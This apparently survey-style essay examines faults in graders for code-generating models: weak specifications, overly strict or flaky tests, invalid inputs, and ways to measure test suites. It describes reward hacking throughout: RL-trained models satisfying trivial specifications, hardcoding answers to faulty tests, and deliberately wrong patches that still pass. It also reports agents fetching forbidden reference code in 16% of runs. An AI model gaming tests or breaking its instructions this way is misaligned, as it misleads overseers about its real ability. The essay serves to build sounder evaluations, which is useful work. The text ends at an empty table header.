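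The researchers then inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and data source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original task. These rates apply only to tasks that a model had solved. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so their share among all tasks may be lower.

Models make similar mistakes when they write specifications. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), one task required pairs of numbers with no common factor. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. For another task, its specification checked that the chosen rectangle was possible but not that it was the best one. The same gap appears when a specification requires the output to be the sum of some run but doesn't require that no run has a larger sum.

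A specification can also be wrong because its author relied on the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that models shown an incorrect program more often wrote a specification that was wrong because of the program than one that was merely too weak. The properties a grader checks should therefore be written from the task statement, before anyone reads the submissions.

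### Whether an optimizer finds degenerate programs by itself

The model that returned the empty list had no special training for such tasks and no plain-language description, so it was solving the task as the specification stated it. Training can make such answers more common because each one earns the full reward.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model with RLVR to complete Dafny programs. The grader rejected any change to the specification. It gave a reward of 1.0 for a verified program and 0.1 for one that compiled but failed verification. On 265 held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, so between 53% and 58% of the programs passed verification at the peak.

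Tan then examined the outputs for five of these tasks. One specification required only that the result be at least 0, and the model's program returned 0. Another included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. The second program is correct, so it isn't degenerate, but it isn't evidence that the model could have solved the task without the helper. These five tasks show that training can reward such shortcuts, but they are too few to estimate how much of the improvement came from them.

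Tan used another language model to screen a larger collection for faithful, nontrivial specifications, which left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. A new training run on these reached a peak held-out reward of 0.247. The screening also removed easy tasks, and the collection included new sources, so the difference between the two peaks doesn't measure the effect of weak specifications.

Nobody supplied the constant 0 in Tan's experiment or the lists of train names that Helff and colleagues found. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* is weaker evidence about whether solvers find exploits unaided, because its experiments let simple optimizers choose from a fixed pool of answer templates, some of which exploited bugs in a math grader. One optimizer reached an average reward of 0.97, while a stricter grader accepted only 15% of its answers. This shows that rewards favor an exploit once a solver tries it. None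 of these experiments shows a model inventing something as contrived as `cut_at_smallest`, so removing constants and other short programs is the first priority.

### A complete specification or a reference solution

For the largest-run task, a complete specification saves no work:

```python
def complete(xs, out):
    sums = [sum(xs[i:j]) for i in range(len(xs))
            for j in range(i + 1, len(xs) + 1)]
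    return out in sums and all(s <= out for s in sums)
```

Replacing the last line with `return max(sums)` turns this check into the slow reference solution. The two take about the same time to write and run.

A specification is better when several outputs are valid, or when checking an answer is easier than finding it. Factoring a large number can take a very long time, but it is quick to multiply the proposed factors and test whether each is prime.

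Formal specifications can take a long time to write. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to specify 50 entry-level programs, or 4.4 hours per program. A reference solution for such a program usually takes far less time. Proofs add more work. Tan reports that published projects often need three to ten lines of proof per line of code. A grader that only runs the specification as a test doesn't need the proofs.

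Language models may make specifications easier to write. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, the generated specifications for 106 of 110 programs were logically equivalent to ones written by experts. That system had test cases to expose bad specifications, and some of its attempts were too weak or too strong even though the code passed verification against them. An evaluator who has both a reference solution and a specification can check one against the other before grading starts, and any disagreement means that at least one of them is wrong.

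## Correct code that tests reject

Each property added to reject a trivial wrong program may also reject a correct one. False rejections can come from false properties and faulty reference solutions. They can also occur when the stored answer is only one of several valid ones, the test checks a requirement missing from the task description, or the input breaks the task's rules. A correct program can also exceed a time limit or fail by chance.

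### One stored answer among several valid ones

Suppose a task gives some numbered steps and links, where the link (a, b) means step a must come before step b. The program must return an order that satisfies every link, which programmers call a topological sort. With four steps and the links (1, 3), (2, 3) and (3, 4), there are two right answers: 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 1, 3, 4.

Two textbook methods give different correct orders for this input. One repeatedly takes the lowest-numbered remaining step whose prerequisites are already in the order, and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. The other follows the links from each step as far as they lead, adds each step to the front of the order once all the steps that depend on it are in place, and returns 2, 1, 3, 4. If the grader compares output only with the first order, it rejects a correct program that uses the second method.

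Storing every valid answer is rarely possible. As Wang and colleagues point out in their work on *CodeContests+*, n steps can have up to n! valid orders, which is already 3,628,800 for ten steps without links. A checker accepts them all:

```python
def check(n, links, order):
    if sorted(order) != list(range(1, n + 1)):
        return False
    place = {step: i for i, step in enumerate(order)}
    return all(place[a] < place[b] for a, b in links)
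```

It accepts both right answers and rejects 1, 3, 2, 4 because step 3 comes before step 2. The first condition matters as much as the links, because without it a checker that skipped missing steps would accept an empty list.

The evaluator could instead change the task so that only one answer is right, for instance by asking for the valid order with the smallest first number, then the smallest second number, and so on. The stored answer then works again, but the evaluator has to include the rule in the problem statement, and programs that use the second method need extra work to follow it.

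CodeContests, a large collection of contest problems for training models, had no custom checkers. Wang and colleagues ran its tests on up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect human submissions for each of 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions and at least 90% of the incorrect ones. These tests would look excellent to someone who measured only how many incorrect programs they rejected. The researchers attribute the false rejections to missing checkers and invalid inputs, but don't say how many problems each affected.

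### Requirements the task never stated

Contest judges write their tests from a problem statement, but tests for real software often come from the developers who wrote the fix. SWE-bench, a benchmark for coding agents, uses issues already resolved in 12 Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the grader runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and passes with the developers' fix, while the second passes on both and shows whether the new code has broken anything. Whoever wrote the first group already had a fix, and may have tested how it works internally instead of the behavior users would notice.

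*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a task from the software that manages Linux machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The command `waagent -help` printed a help text that omitted the option `-show-configuration`. The researchers' tool added the option to the text that `usage()` prints, confirmed that it appeared, and scored zero. The developers had changed `usage()` to return the text as a string, and the only test that decided the grade searched the returned string. The task did not specify that `usage()` should return anything.

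A test that runs the command, as a user would, accepts both designs:

```python
import subprocess

def test_help():
    run = subprocess.run(["waagent", "-help"], capture_output=True, text=True)
    assert "-show-configuration" in run.stdout + run.stderr
```

Liu and colleagues looked for such problems in 17,861 tasks from three training collections. In every task, the tests failed on the buggy code and passed on the developers' fix, which is the usual check. A language model then wrote correct fixes that differed from the developers' and plausible fixes that were wrong, and ran both through the grader used in training. It judged the tests too strict in 3,143 tasks (17.6%) and aimed at something other than the issue in 885 (5.0%). In another 5,351 (30.0%), it judged them too loose because a wrong fix received full marks.

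Overly strict tests affected 8% of the tasks from R2E-Gym, 18% of those from Scale-SWE and 23% of those from SWE-rebench V2. Scale-SWE's creators had tried to prevent this by telling the model that wrote the tests not to call newly added functions directly, and by having another model write each issue from the tests.

These rates depend on the judge. The scores came from running code, but the judge decided which fixes were correct and wrote the records of what it ran. The researchers backed up the "too loose" label with a training experiment, but did not do so for the "too strict" label. The 17.6% could be too high if the judge mistook wrong fixes for correct ones, or too low if it didn't think of a correct fix that a test would reject.

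Sometimes the task description is at fault rather than the test. Cookiecutter, a tool that creates projects from templates, deleted existing files if a hook (a script that runs during project creation) failed. The issue mentioned only hooks, but two of the three deciding tests checked that the files also survived when a template used an undefined variable. A fix that followed the issue exactly passed only one of the three tests and received no credit. Users would want the files to survive either way, so the judge rewrote the issue to cover any failure after the tool starts creating the project.

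It rewrote 1,233 issues for similar reasons, though no second model reviewed the new versions. Rewriting the Azure issue would have meant specifying that `usage()` must return a string, which would copy the developers' design. The researchers dropped such tasks. Someone with more time could keep them by replacing the tests.

A grader can also be too strict in how it combines results. R2E-Gym tasks come with a recorded list of which tests should pass and which should fail, and a solution's results must match it exactly. A solution that fixed the bug and also made an unrelated test on the "should fail" list pass would get no reward.

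### Security tests that copy the original fix

An attack can often be blocked in several ways, so tests tied to one of them are especially likely to reject correct code. In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared two test suites for the same tasks, one written by project maintainers alongside their security fixes and one generated by a language model. They ran both suites on 2,450 working solutions that two coding agents had written for 347 tasks.

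The two suites gave the same verdict on 2,271 solutions, and the researchers accepted it. For the other 179, they had a language model attack each solution to find out whether it was vulnerable. They checked 33 of the model's rulings by hand and overturned two. Measured against the resulting labels, the maintainers' tests rejected 16.7% of the secure solutions and the generated tests rejected 2.8%. The paper's term for these rejections is "false positives". Each suite caught about 98% of the vulnerable solutions.

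The table sorts the 179 wrong verdicts by cause.

| Wrong verdict | Cause | Maintainers' tests | Generated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| False rejection | Test requires a detail of the original fix | 68 | 4 |
| False rejection | Test requires protection against a different weakness | 9 | 5 |
| False rejection | Other, such as flaky runs and time or memory limits | 29 | 9 |
| False acceptance | Test tries only one input or one path through the code | 23 | 11 |
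| False acceptance | Test can't detect the vulnerable behavior | 7 | 14 |
| Total | | 136 | 43 |

Of the 68 rejections over a detail of the fix, 34 came from tests that required a correct result in one exact form, and 20 from tests that accepted only one of the possible safe reactions to an attack. Another 7 depended on the wording or type of an error, and 7 on a helper function that exists only in the original fix.

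One of these tests comes from Keras, a library for neural networks. Loading a model file from a stranger could run code hidden in it. The maintainers' fix refuses to load such files and shows an error containing the words "arbitrary code execution", and their test checks for those words. One agent's solution refused the file with a different message. Another used a restricted loader that accepts only genuine neural-network parts. Both stopped the attack but failed the maintainers' test. The generated test hid code in a model file and checked whether it ran, so both solutions passed.

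The main fix is therefore to check the effect of an attack. Among tasks with at least one secure solution, 87% of the generated suites checked it, compared with 48% of the maintainers' suites. A test that checks the effect can still reject secure code if it also requires an arbitrary value. On the 82 tasks where both suites checked the effect, the maintainers' tests rejected 12.7% of secure solutions and the generated tests rejected 3.1%.

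The true rejection rates may be higher for both suites, because a secure solution that both suites rejected counts as vulnerable here. Wang and colleagues were also evaluating their own tool, though their table shows that its generated tests were more often unable to detect the vulnerable behavior. For example, a test for a bug in following web redirects can't detect the bug if it replaces the network client with a fake that never follows redirects.

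A test that fails whenever an error message changes can be useful to a project's maintainers, but it becomes a problem when someone reuses it to grade solutions by people who have never seen that message. On 33 of the 183 tasks with a secure solution, the maintainers' tests rejected every secure solution the agents had written.

### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 because some tasks in the original benchmark were impossible to solve. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them still had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

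The 59.4% figure covers only 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems (27.6%). OpenAI chose those problems because models failed them, and faulty tests can cause such failures, so the figure can't be extended to the whole benchmark. Still, 59.4% of 138 is 82, so at least 16.4% of the benchmark has faulty tests, even if the other 362 problems are all sound.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark as well. In *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, OpenAI judges about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks (roughly 220) to be broken. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, AI agents first investigated the tasks by running tests and inspecting files, and five software engineers then reviewed each task flagged as suspicious. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular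 AI coding test is broken* describes the faulty tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading.

The 30% includes tasks whose tests check too little, so it isn't a false rejection rate either. The human reviewers found such weak tests in 9.4% of tasks. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit that comes closer to measuring false rejections. That audit classed 15–24% of the tasks as unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. Some of the tests required the exact class names the developers had chosen.

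Models still pass some of the broken tasks. On the public tasks, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can get at most 70% from the sound ones, so a score of 80.3% must include broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Tests that check too little could explain nearly all of these passes. A model that had seen the developers' fix during training could also pass a test that rejects other correct fixes.

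### Inputs that break the task's own rules

Topological sorting works only if the links never form a loop. Suppose someone makes a new test by randomly changing one number in the earlier example, so that (1, 3) becomes (4, 3). Steps 3 and 4 now have to come before each other, so no valid order exists. The first textbook method returns 1, 2 and stops, because each remaining step depends on the other. The second method, if it skips steps it has already visited, returns 2, 3, 4, 1.

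Both programs are correct on every valid input, but neither output is meaningful for this invalid one. If the first program is the reference solution, the grader stores "1, 2" as the right answer and rejects the second program. If the grader uses a checker instead of a stored answer, every program fails, including the reference, so an evaluator who grades the reference first will notice the problem.

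CodeContests got most of its tests by randomly changing existing test inputs. When Wang and colleagues checked about 1.18 million of its tests with validators, only 67.1% met the input constraints of their problems. A correct program can still pass an invalid test if it happens to give the stored output. But a grader that requires every test to pass will reject a correct program that fails just one in a hundred.

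The fix is to run a validator on every input before computing the expected output. For topological sorting, the validator can run the first textbook method and check that it places every step. *CodeContests+* replaced the old tests with validated ones and added checkers. That nearly doubled the number of problems whose tests accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of incorrect ones. A smaller version with 25 tests per problem, about a quarter of the original number, had over 80% more such problems than CodeContests, so the improvement didn't come from running more tests.

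### Time and memory limits

If a task states a time limit, a program that exceeds it hasn't met the requirements and should be rejected. Rejecting a program for being slow is a false rejection if the task didn't require speed, or if the limit is so tight that the result depends on the machine.

On a list of 1,000 elements, the slow reference solution for the largest-run task makes about 167 million additions, which can take a few seconds in Python. It would fail a test with a one-second limit, although it returns the right answer for every list. The code with the all-negative bug scans the list only once, so it would finish in time and pass the same test on most lists.

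Few studies have measured how often this happens. In *AuraForge*, time and memory limits caused 9 of the 18 false rejections by generated tests, or 1.4% of the 635 secure solutions. All nine came from three tasks about denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker sends input that uses up a program's time or memory. Even the maintainers' original fix exceeded the limits on some runs. The researchers recommend checking that the program refuses the malicious input or does only a bounded amount of work. For instance, a test could count the entries a program processes, a number that is the same on any machine.

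The number of programs running at once can also change a test's verdict. Before improving the tests for 5,351 tasks, Liu and colleagues reran the original tests on each task's buggy code and on the developers' fix. Both versions had previously given the right result, but in 136 tasks (2.5%) at least one no longer did. When the researchers reran a sample of these tasks with fewer programs running at the same time, about one in five gave the right results again.

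When the task doesn't test speed, the time limit only has to stop programs that would run forever, so it can be generous and the inputs can be small. When speed matters, the evaluator can follow contest judges and set the limit well above the running time of the slowest solution that should pass. Timing that solution on the grading machine, under the same load as the submissions, makes the limit fairer than a fixed number of seconds. If a submission narrowly misses the limit, the evaluator should run it again on an idle machine.

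### Flaky tests

A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on another with the same code. Even a small failure rate can cause many correct programs to be rejected, because a program usually has to pass every test. If each test fails at random 1% of the time, independently of the others, a correct program passes 100 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Random failures per test | Correct program passes 10 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
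|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Few tests are flaky in practice. Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues (2026) report in *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* that 2–4% of tests are flaky in datasets that rely on repeated runs. In their own dataset of 54,468 tests from 57 projects, 1,319 (2.4%) were flaky. They chose projects with known flaky tests, so a typical project may have fewer. But if 3 tests in a suite of 100 each fail independently 5% of the time, a correct program still fails the suite on 14% of runs.

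*AuraForge* graded 3,190 attempts twice with each project's ordinary functional tests. It had to discard 351 attempts (11%) because the tests passed in one grading and failed in the other.

Gültekin and colleagues searched the logs of automated test runs on GitHub for tests that had both passed and failed on the same version of the code, and found 86, all of which tested whole web applications. Problems with the network or an outside service caused the inconsistent results in 27% of them, configuration problems in 8%, leftover data from earlier tests in 6%, and poor timing in 1%. For the other 58%, they couldn't find a cause in the test code or the log. One test, which waited for live price data on a token-trading site, failed 44 times and passed 3 times on the same code.

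Tests of small functions rarely depend on a network, but they can still be flaky if they draw new random inputs on each run and check a false property.

The simplest way to find flaky tests is to run the reference solution many times before grading. A test that fails 1% of the time has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 500 runs. For a test that fails 0.1% of the time, the chance is 39%, and a hundred such tests would reject about one correct program in ten. For the FlakeFlagger dataset, even 10,000 runs of each project's tests missed some flaky ones. Reading the test code isn't a substitute for repeated runs. Language models that Gültekin and colleagues trained to recognize flaky tests from their code did no better on unfamiliar projects than a program that gives the same answer for every test.

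During grading, the evaluator can rerun a failed test and accept a pass on the second try. This lowers a 1% random failure rate to 0.01% and raises a correct program's chance of passing all 100 tests from 37% to 99%. But reruns take computing time, which for one database product at the software company SAP comes to 500 hours per day. Rerunning also helps only if the second run is independent of the first. If the price feed is down for an hour, an immediate rerun will fail too, so giving the test a saved copy of the price data is better.

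Reruns also make it easier to pass by luck. With one rerun per failed test, a program that guesses on ten yes/no tests passes them all 5.6% of the time instead of 0.1%. The evaluator should therefore allow reruns only for tests on which the reference solution has also failed at random. If the reference passes a test a thousand times and the submission fails it once in twenty, the submission probably has an intermittent bug.

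### Why a faulty test invites hardcoding

Suppose the largest-run suite contains a typing error, and one visible test says that [4, -6, 1] gives 5. A correct program returns 4 and fails. A solver who has to pass can add a special case:

```python
def special_case(xs):
    return 5 if xs == [4, -6, 1] else correct(xs)
```

This program passes but is wrong on a valid input. The grader rejects every correct program, so a solver can pass only by submitting an incorrect one.

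A test with an invalid input puts the same pressure on the solver to hardcode, but does less harm. A solver can pass the test that expects 0 for the empty list by adding a line for empty lists, and the program stays correct on every valid list. A correct program can also pass a test that accepts only one of several valid answers, but if the solver can't work out the rule for choosing that answer, copying it is the surest way to pass. Tight time limits also favor stored answers, because looking one up takes almost no time.

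In reinforcement learning, if a faulty test rejects all 16 attempts at a task, they get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. If one attempt then hardcodes the faulty answer, its advantage is about +3.87, and each of the 15 others gets about −0.26, including any correct solutions. In the earlier example where 4 of 16 attempts passed, each passing one got only +1.73. The rarer the special case is, the more strongly the update reinforces it. This could partly explain the high rate of cheating that Gabor and colleagues saw on faulty problems.

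Hiding an overly specific test prevents the solver from copying its answer, but the solver may already know the developers' fix. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix for some SWE-bench Verified problems. A model that remembers the Keras fix can write the exact error message the test requires, while a model that works out its own solution has to guess it. Agents can also look up the fix. *AuraForge* found that agents retrieved the reference code in 16% of 5,174 runs with access to the internet and the projects' version histories, although their instructions forbade it. An agent that copies the developers' code will also match every unstated detail that the tests require, though those runs don't show whether strict tests were the reason agents retrieved it.

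## Measuring a test suite before it is used

Before a suite grades any submissions, an evaluator can run it on programs already known to be correct or wrong, and count how many correct programs it rejects and how many wrong ones it accepts. The evaluator then repairs the suite and measures it again on programs that were not used in the repair.

### Collecting the programs

The correct programs should solve the task in different ways, because a test can depend on a detail that only some solutions share. For the largest-run task, they could include the one-pass solution, the slow reference and the following program, which overwrites the list as it works:

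```python
def in_place(xs):
    for i in range(1, len(xs)):
        xs[i] += max(0, xs[i - 1])
    return max(xs)
```

Some of the wrong programs should be real failed attempts. The evaluator can plant others, including hardcoded ones, which a short function can build from the visible tests of any task:

```python
def plant(visible, fallback):
    answers = {tuple(xs): out for xs, out in visible}
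    return lambda xs: answers.get(tuple(xs), fallback(xs))
```

A fallback that always returns 0 gives the table program, and `max` gives the table-with-fallback program. A third fallback returns the larger of the list's largest element and its sum, which gives a hardcoded program that is right much more often.

These, together with the positives-only program, the all-negative bug and `cut_at_smallest`, make six wrong programs. Suppose the evaluator starts with the hidden tests [7], [5, -9, 2, 2] and [1, 1, 1], then adds a test whenever a wrong program passes every test so far.

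| Hidden tests | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The first three | 4 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| Plus [3, -1, 3] and [-2, -7] | 2 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| Plus [-1, 3, -1, 3] | 0 of 6 | 0 of 3 |

The final suite looks perfect on these six programs because the evaluator chose its last three tests by looking at them. Two other wrong programs pass all six hidden tests. One ignores runs longer than three elements, and the other considers only runs that touch an end of the list. The list [-9, 1, 1, 1, 1, -9] would catch both, but the evaluator would need more programs to measure the repaired suite.

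### What the counts can support

Results for planted programs are best reported individually, because a percentage would depend on which programs the evaluator chose to plant. For example, adding ten lookup-table programs that are easy to catch would lower the false acceptance rate without improving the suite. To predict how often the suite will err in use, the evaluator needs a sample of real attempts similar to those the suite will grade.

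The sample also has to be large enough. By the same formula as for random tests, a suite that rejects none of three randomly sampled correct programs could still have a false rejection rate as high as 63%. Getting this limit below 5% takes 59 correct programs with no rejections.

The two error rates should be kept separate, because a single accuracy figure depends on the sample as well as the suite. A grader that rejects everything is right 50% of the time if half of the solutions in the sample are correct, and 75% of the time if only a quarter are.

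### Wrong patches that real tasks accept

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, planted wrong programs in existing coding tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches meant to change what the program does while still passing its tests. Rajan then ran each patch against the project's own tests.

The tests for 14 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (29%) accepted at least one of these patches. Nine did so in the first round, and five more did so after the model had read the logs of its failures. The model had only one attempt at each of 20 R2E-Gym tasks. Sixteen of these gave a usable result, and the tests for 4 of the 16 (25%) accepted the wrong patch. It is fairer to compare that figure with the first-round rate on SWE-bench Verified, which was 18%. With only 16 tasks, the true R2E-Gym rate could be from about 10% to 50%.

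Rajan treats both rates as lower limits, since a better attacker with more attempts would probably break more tasks. However, running the tests shows only that a patch passed. The claim that the patch was wrong seems to rest on the instructions to the model, because the method has no separate check. The SWE-bench tasks came from just two of the benchmark's 12 projects, Astropy and Django. Even so, the result is close to that of the much larger *Arctic-SWE* audit, which judged the tests too loose in 30% of training tasks. The SWE-bench part cost about six dollars in model fees, so measuring a test suite this way is cheap.

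To find out whether weak tests inflate real scores, Rajan looked up the results of 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. On average, their solve rate was 25.6 percentage points higher on the 14 tasks with weak tests than on the other 35. Part of this gap arose because the tasks with weak tests were easier. Among tasks that human developers had rated equally difficult, the gap was 14.1 points, and 123 of the 134 submissions did better on the tasks with weak tests.

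The paper gives a narrow 95% confidence interval for this gap, from 11.8 to 16.5 points, but it treats the 134 submissions as separate studies even though they all attempted the same 49 tasks. If the 14 tasks with weak tests are easier in some way that the difficulty ratings miss, nearly every submission will show a gap. For a submission that solves 60% of tasks, chance differences between a group of 14 and a group of 35 have a standard error of about 15 points, and more submissions don't add more tasks. The analysis also didn't check whether the submitted patches were wrong. The gap is what one would expect if weak tests inflated scores, but it doesn't establish the size of the effect.

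The audit also shows the danger of combining error rates. Rajan gave each task a quality score, with 30% of the weight on how many wrong patches it rejected and the rest on three other measures. By this score, 38 of the 50 tasks originally selected were good enough to keep, 11 needed repair and 1 needed removal. But 14 tasks had accepted wrong patches, so at least two of them were among the 38 to be kept.

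### Running new tests on the reference first

For the 11 tasks marked for repair, a language model wrote new tests to block the wrong patches. A model then read each new test and judged, by majority vote over three answers, whether it would catch the wrong patch it targeted. The judge approved repairs for 10 of the 11 tasks.

Rajan then ran 8 of the 24 approved pairs, each consisting of a test and a wrong patch. Only one worked as intended. Six of the tests failed on the reference solution, and the remaining one was in a form that the test runner couldn't detect. One of the six expected Django's `escape()` function to turn HTML codes back into ordinary characters, which is the opposite of what it does. Another used the wrong name for an imported class. The judge had reasoned correctly about what these tests would check if they worked, but it missed the errors that kept them from working.

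In a second attempt, the system ran every new test on the reference solution before sending it to the judge. The reference solution failed 65 (62%) of the 105 tests with a clear result. The system discarded those tests and asked for replacements, and it ultimately counted 9 of the 11 tasks as repaired. A calculation without replacements gave only 3. A plain request for more tests worked as well as one that asked the model to check different aspects of the program.

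The nine repairs still rest partly on opinion, because a model judged whether each test would catch the wrong patch only by reading the test. Running the test on that patch would have shown whether it did. A new test should pass on the reference and fail on the program it was written to catch, and both are easy to check.

Passing on one reference doesn't show that other correct programs will pass too. The Azure test that required `usage()` to return a string passed on the developers' own fix, for example. Something similar can happen in the largest-run task if the random-testing loop contains this line:

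```python
if program(xs) != reference(xs):
```

The reference and the one-pass solution both pass, but `in_place` fails even though it returns the right answer. Python calls the submission first, so `in_place` changes [2, 3] to [2, 5] and returns 5, and the reference then adds up the altered list and returns 7. The earlier loop avoided this by computing the expected answer first and giving the program a copy of the list. An evaluator who tried no correct program except the reference would never discover the fault.

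If a test rejects one correct solution in ten, it takes 29 independent correct programs to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen.

### Error rates of contest suites

Such programs are easiest to collect from programming contests, since contest sites have already judged millions of submissions. Wang and colleagues used 1.72 million of these submissions to compare the *CodeContests+* tests with the original CodeContests tests. The comparison took more than 300 million program runs. They published both error rates for each problem and selected a subset of problems that met their 90% thresholds.

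Such thresholds are less reliable for problems with few correct submissions, and some problems had only ten. A suite that rejects 20% of correct programs overall has a 38% chance of rejecting at most one of ten, and so of meeting the threshold. With 100 correct submissions, that chance falls below 1%. Choosing problems by their measured rates also favors those whose rates came out better than their true rates by chance, so the chosen subset needs to be measured again on new submissions.

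Zhou and colleagues ran five test suites on the same 195,988 human submissions, 26 for each of 7,538 problems. Half of the submissions were correct. *CodeContests+* rejected 31.6% of the correct submissions, compared with 46.3% for the original CodeContests tests, but accepted slightly more of the wrong ones, 8.6% compared with 7.7%. The researchers' own system, *AutoCode*, had the lowest rates of both errors, rejecting 14.1% of correct submissions and accepting 3.7% of wrong ones.

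In another test, on 720 newer Codeforces problems with 33 programs each written by language models, *AutoCode* accepted 1.3% of wrong programs and rejected 1.2% of correct ones. It uses three kinds of test generator, which produce small inputs, random or extreme inputs, and inputs that make slow programs run out of time. Removing any one of them raised the share of wrong programs accepted by at most 0.4 percentage points. For interactive problems, the system makes slightly altered copies of the reference solution, as in mutation testing, and keeps the judging program that accepts the original and rejects the most copies.

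The abstract of *AutoCode* reports nearly 99% agreement with official verdicts for its tests, compared with less than 81% for HardTests, another collection of generated tests. But the higher figure, 98.7%, comes from newer problems on which the researchers could not run HardTests. On the problems shared by both, agreement was 91.1% for *AutoCode* and 81.0% for HardTests. Many suites for the newer problems still made errors, as only 85.6% of those problems had the right verdict for all 33 programs.

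### When a new test fails a "correct" program

Shi and colleagues measured false acceptance in *CodeContests+* before and after adding inputs from *CodeHacker*, their automated hacking system. The added inputs cut the rate from 14.3% to 3.7% on 1,000 problems with an ordinary checker and from 16.0% to 4.0% on 1,000 with a custom one.

The system had written tests to break submissions that passed the old tests but that the contest site had rejected. The paper's main text doesn't name a separate set of submissions for the second measurement, so part of the improvement may come from those same submissions. The same problem arose with the six wrong largest-run programs.

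On the problems with custom checkers, removing invalid inputs raised false acceptance from 17.8% to 17.9%, because a few wrong programs had failed only on inputs that no correct program had to handle. An evaluator who saw only this increase might restore the invalid inputs. Better checkers then lowered false acceptance to 16.0% and false rejection from 4.5% to 3.4%.

The attack tests raised false rejection again, by about 0.2 points in both groups. Shi and colleagues argue that the newly rejected submissions contained bugs that the contest's own tests had missed. That is plausible, as namespace_std's overflow bug shows. Competitive programmers also reviewed 600 of the new tests and found all of them valid, so by the 3/n rule, probably fewer than about 0.5% of the tests are invalid. But the explanation would be more convincing if the reviewers had also examined the newly rejected programs.

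When Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added tests to CodeContests problems in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, a new failure could mean that the test was invalid, the program was mislabeled, or the problem was unsuitable. A language model wrote ten input generators per problem, and the researchers drew 15 candidate tests from each, keeping only those on which the outputs of human solutions agreed. They then removed tests that caused many timeouts or crashes, relabeled solutions whose labels conflicted with the remaining tests' results, and dropped problems with too few correct solutions or too many mislabeled ones. This left 2,723 of the 12,275 problems.

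This is a reasonable way to build a clean collection, though Chambon and colleagues acknowledge that it discards usable material to get better labels. It is less suitable for measuring a suite. If a program is relabeled as wrong because the new tests reject it, that rejection can no longer be counted as false, even if the tests were mistaken. Requiring supposedly correct solutions to agree has a similar effect. If one of them has a rare bug, a strict rule would discard the input that exposes it, because the solutions disagree on that input.

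An evaluator who wants an independent measurement should not settle disputed labels by the new test's verdict alone. For the largest-run task, a person can work out the answer for a short list by hand. The report should then give the number of labels changed and the error rates before and after the change.

### Mistakes by people and by models

It matters who wrote the wrong programs, as well as how many there are. Ma and colleagues found that tests produced mainly by language models missed errors in human programs much more often than errors in model-written ones. The model-written programs clustered together when mapped by their patterns of error, while the human ones were widely scattered. A suite tuned to catch models' common mistakes can therefore look thorough when checked only against model-written programs and still miss errors in human code.

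The results were worst when a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs. Few of these tests passed a check against a correct solution, and those that did often caught less than 60% of wrong human submissions. Models' own programs also did much better on such tests than on official contest tests. If the same model writes the tests and the programs used to measure them, it can overlook the same case in both.

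A rough calculation from Shi and colleagues' figures suggests the same. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell from 83.3% to 81.6% with the stronger tests. If the stronger tests are right, 18.4% of the model's programs were wrong, and the old tests had accepted about 9% of those (1.7 out of 18.4), compared with 14% to 16% of wrong human submissions. The two figures may not cover the same problems.

It is safer to measure a test suite on both human-written and model-written incorrect programs, and to report the results separately, even if the suite will grade only models. Some model-written programs passed LiveCodeBench and then failed on LeetCode, which shows that models also make errors that generated tests miss.

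As with random tests, a high average detection rate can hide gaps in individual suites. Ma and colleagues measured their method on 270 recent problems with about 41 wrong submissions each. It caught 90.6% of the wrong submissions overall, but it caught all of them on only 32.6% of the problems. The method learns partly from wrong submissions, possibly including some of those used to measure it. A version that learned only from correct solutions caught 88.0%, so most of the method's success doesn't depend on any such overlap.

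### A toy grader, step by step

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* shows on a small scale how to measure each check in a grader. Its code tasks are simple, such as reversing a string or counting vowels. The wrong programs include some that store the visible answers, print the expected text instead of returning it, or fail on an edge case.

A grader that accepted printed text and ran only the visible tests let through 55 of 100 wrong programs. Requiring the function to return the answer reduced this to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to 0. Two further checks, for the function's name and for endless loops, left the count at 0. Testing whether they help would require wrong programs that the grader still accepts without them.

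None of the 100 programs was correct, so a grader that rejected everything would also have scored 0. In another part of the study, a tool for checking structured data accepted none of 80 wrong inputs, but only because it couldn't read any of them. A separate test with 16 wrong and 4 correct programs measured both false acceptances and false rejections. The strict grader judged all 20 correctly, but with only four correct programs, its false rejection rate could be as high as 53%.

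### Which figures can be compared

| Measured by | Suite | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
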